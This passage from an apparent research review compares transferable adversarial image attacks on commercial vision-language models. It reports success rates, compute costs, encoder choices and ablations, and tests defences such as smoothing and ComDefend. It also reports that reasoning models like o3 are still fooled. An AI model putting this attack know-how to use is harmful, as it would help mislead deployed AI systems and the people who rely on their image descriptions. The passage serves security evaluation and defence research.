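| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| FOA-Attack | 44 | 45 | 87 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| MPCAttack | 48 | 38 | 98 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more encoders | 73 | 75 | 99 |

Newer models can be harder or easier to fool than older ones. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A change of image encoder could explain either shift, but the two studies also used different judges.

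FOA-Attack's advantage over M-Attack is much smaller in this retest. Jia and colleagues found leads of 7 to 13 points on five commercial models at the same threshold. In the retest, FOA-Attack leads by 2 to 5 points on three models and trails by 2 on a fourth, GPT-6 Luna.

These small differences are well within the variation between runs. At nominally the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scores 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra in three of the paper's tables, and 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol is one of the victims and also the judge for every model. AttackVLM scores at most 3%, so the judge rarely passes unrelated descriptions, but it might rate two descriptions in its own style as more similar. The judge alone probably doesn't explain M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack, because the lead is about 20 points and also appears on victims from other companies.

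A more serious problem with that comparison is that the two attacks use different amounts of computation. M-Attack-V2 uses four encoders and ten crops, so it takes 40 encoder gradients per step, while the original M-Attack takes three. Zhao and colleagues note that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but that is still 4,000 gradients for M-Attack-V2 and 1,500 for M-Attack. Their ablation is better evidence of where the gain comes from.

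| Version of M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 68 | 58 |
| One crop per step | 57 | 44 |
| One crop, no additional target images | 49 | 32 |
| Ten crops, no momentum | 70 | 46 |

With one crop per step, the attack computes only four gradients per step and reaches 57% success on GPT-6 Astra, so extra crops can't account for its whole lead over M-Attack. Without the additional target images it reaches 49%, which suggests that the four encoders and the optimiser also help on Astra. Increasing the number of crops from five to 40 raised success on Astra from 62% to 70%.

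The choice of encoders matters as much as it did for M-Attack. In a test of pairs, two 32-pixel CLIP encoders fooled Claude 3.7 70% of the time, while two 14-pixel ones fooled it 6% of the time. On GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, with 94% against 79%. The final four encoders did about as well as the 32-pixel pair on Claude 3.7 (67%) and reached 99% on GPT-4o. Using several encoders thus protects the attacker against choosing the wrong one, as in the earlier toy ensemble. Zhao and colleagues chose the four using results from the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but not from the newer commercial models in the main test.

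Within the same budget, M-Attack-V2 also changes the image about a quarter more than M-Attack on average. At a budget of 8/255, it still succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT-6 models, while M-Attack reached at most 23%. At 4/255, no attack exceeded 20% on these models.

### Defences and failed transfers

Jia and colleagues tested whether simple processing removes the perturbation before the image reaches the victim model. ComDefend is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images.

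| Processing | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 81 | 16 |
| JPEG compression | 60 | 75 | 14 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 57 | 72 | 3 |
| Median smoothing | 39 | 59 | 4 |
| ComDefend | 35 | 61 | 6 |

Smoothing and ComDefend stop most of the attacks that would have worked on Claude 3.5 but leave more than half of FOA-Attack's successes on GPT-4o. The paper's text gives M-Attack a success rate below 10% under ComDefend on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but its table lists 35% and 37%. The tests don't measure how much the processing harms descriptions of clean images, which a company would need to know before using these defenses.

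Reasoning before answering offers little protection against these attacks. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about the same as against GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 had a 98% success rate against the later o3, which can also reason about the image itself. Sometimes o3 detected suspicious visual artefacts but still described the target.

A targeted attack that fails can still disturb the model's answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that when earlier attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of its descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The success rate counts these descriptions as failures, just as it does correct descriptions of the clean image.

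Other attempts at transfer had little effect. *MAA* (2025) tested attacks designed for smaller vision-language models on MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, using CLIP to measure how much the answers differed from those for clean images. It reports no significant effect and attributes this to differences in architecture and training between surrogate and victim. SGHA-Attack, a 2026 method that matches features at several layers, scored at most 3% in the main comparison of Zhao and colleagues. They lacked its original reference images and used a fallback, so the result may understate how well the method works.

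Wang, Zheng and colleagues isolate the encoder's role in visual question answering by testing a surrogate and victim that differ only in their image encoder. Both use the same language model and the same layer connecting it to the encoder. The attack uses one surrogate and raises the loss on the correct answer instead of matching embeddings. It succeeds if the victim's answer is wrong by the dataset's own criterion, so no language model has to judge similarity. The main tests follow the strict protocol they recommend for classifiers, with a budget of 4/255.

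Perturbations made through an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred weakly to three CLIP encoders trained for robustness, even though everything after the encoder was identical. Transfer was stronger between the robust encoders, as it was between robust classifiers. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 all rely on ordinary encoders, so a victim model with a robust encoder might resist them better. This remains uncertain because the tests used single surrogates, and in the scaling study larger ensembles of ordinary models improved attacks on defended classifiers.
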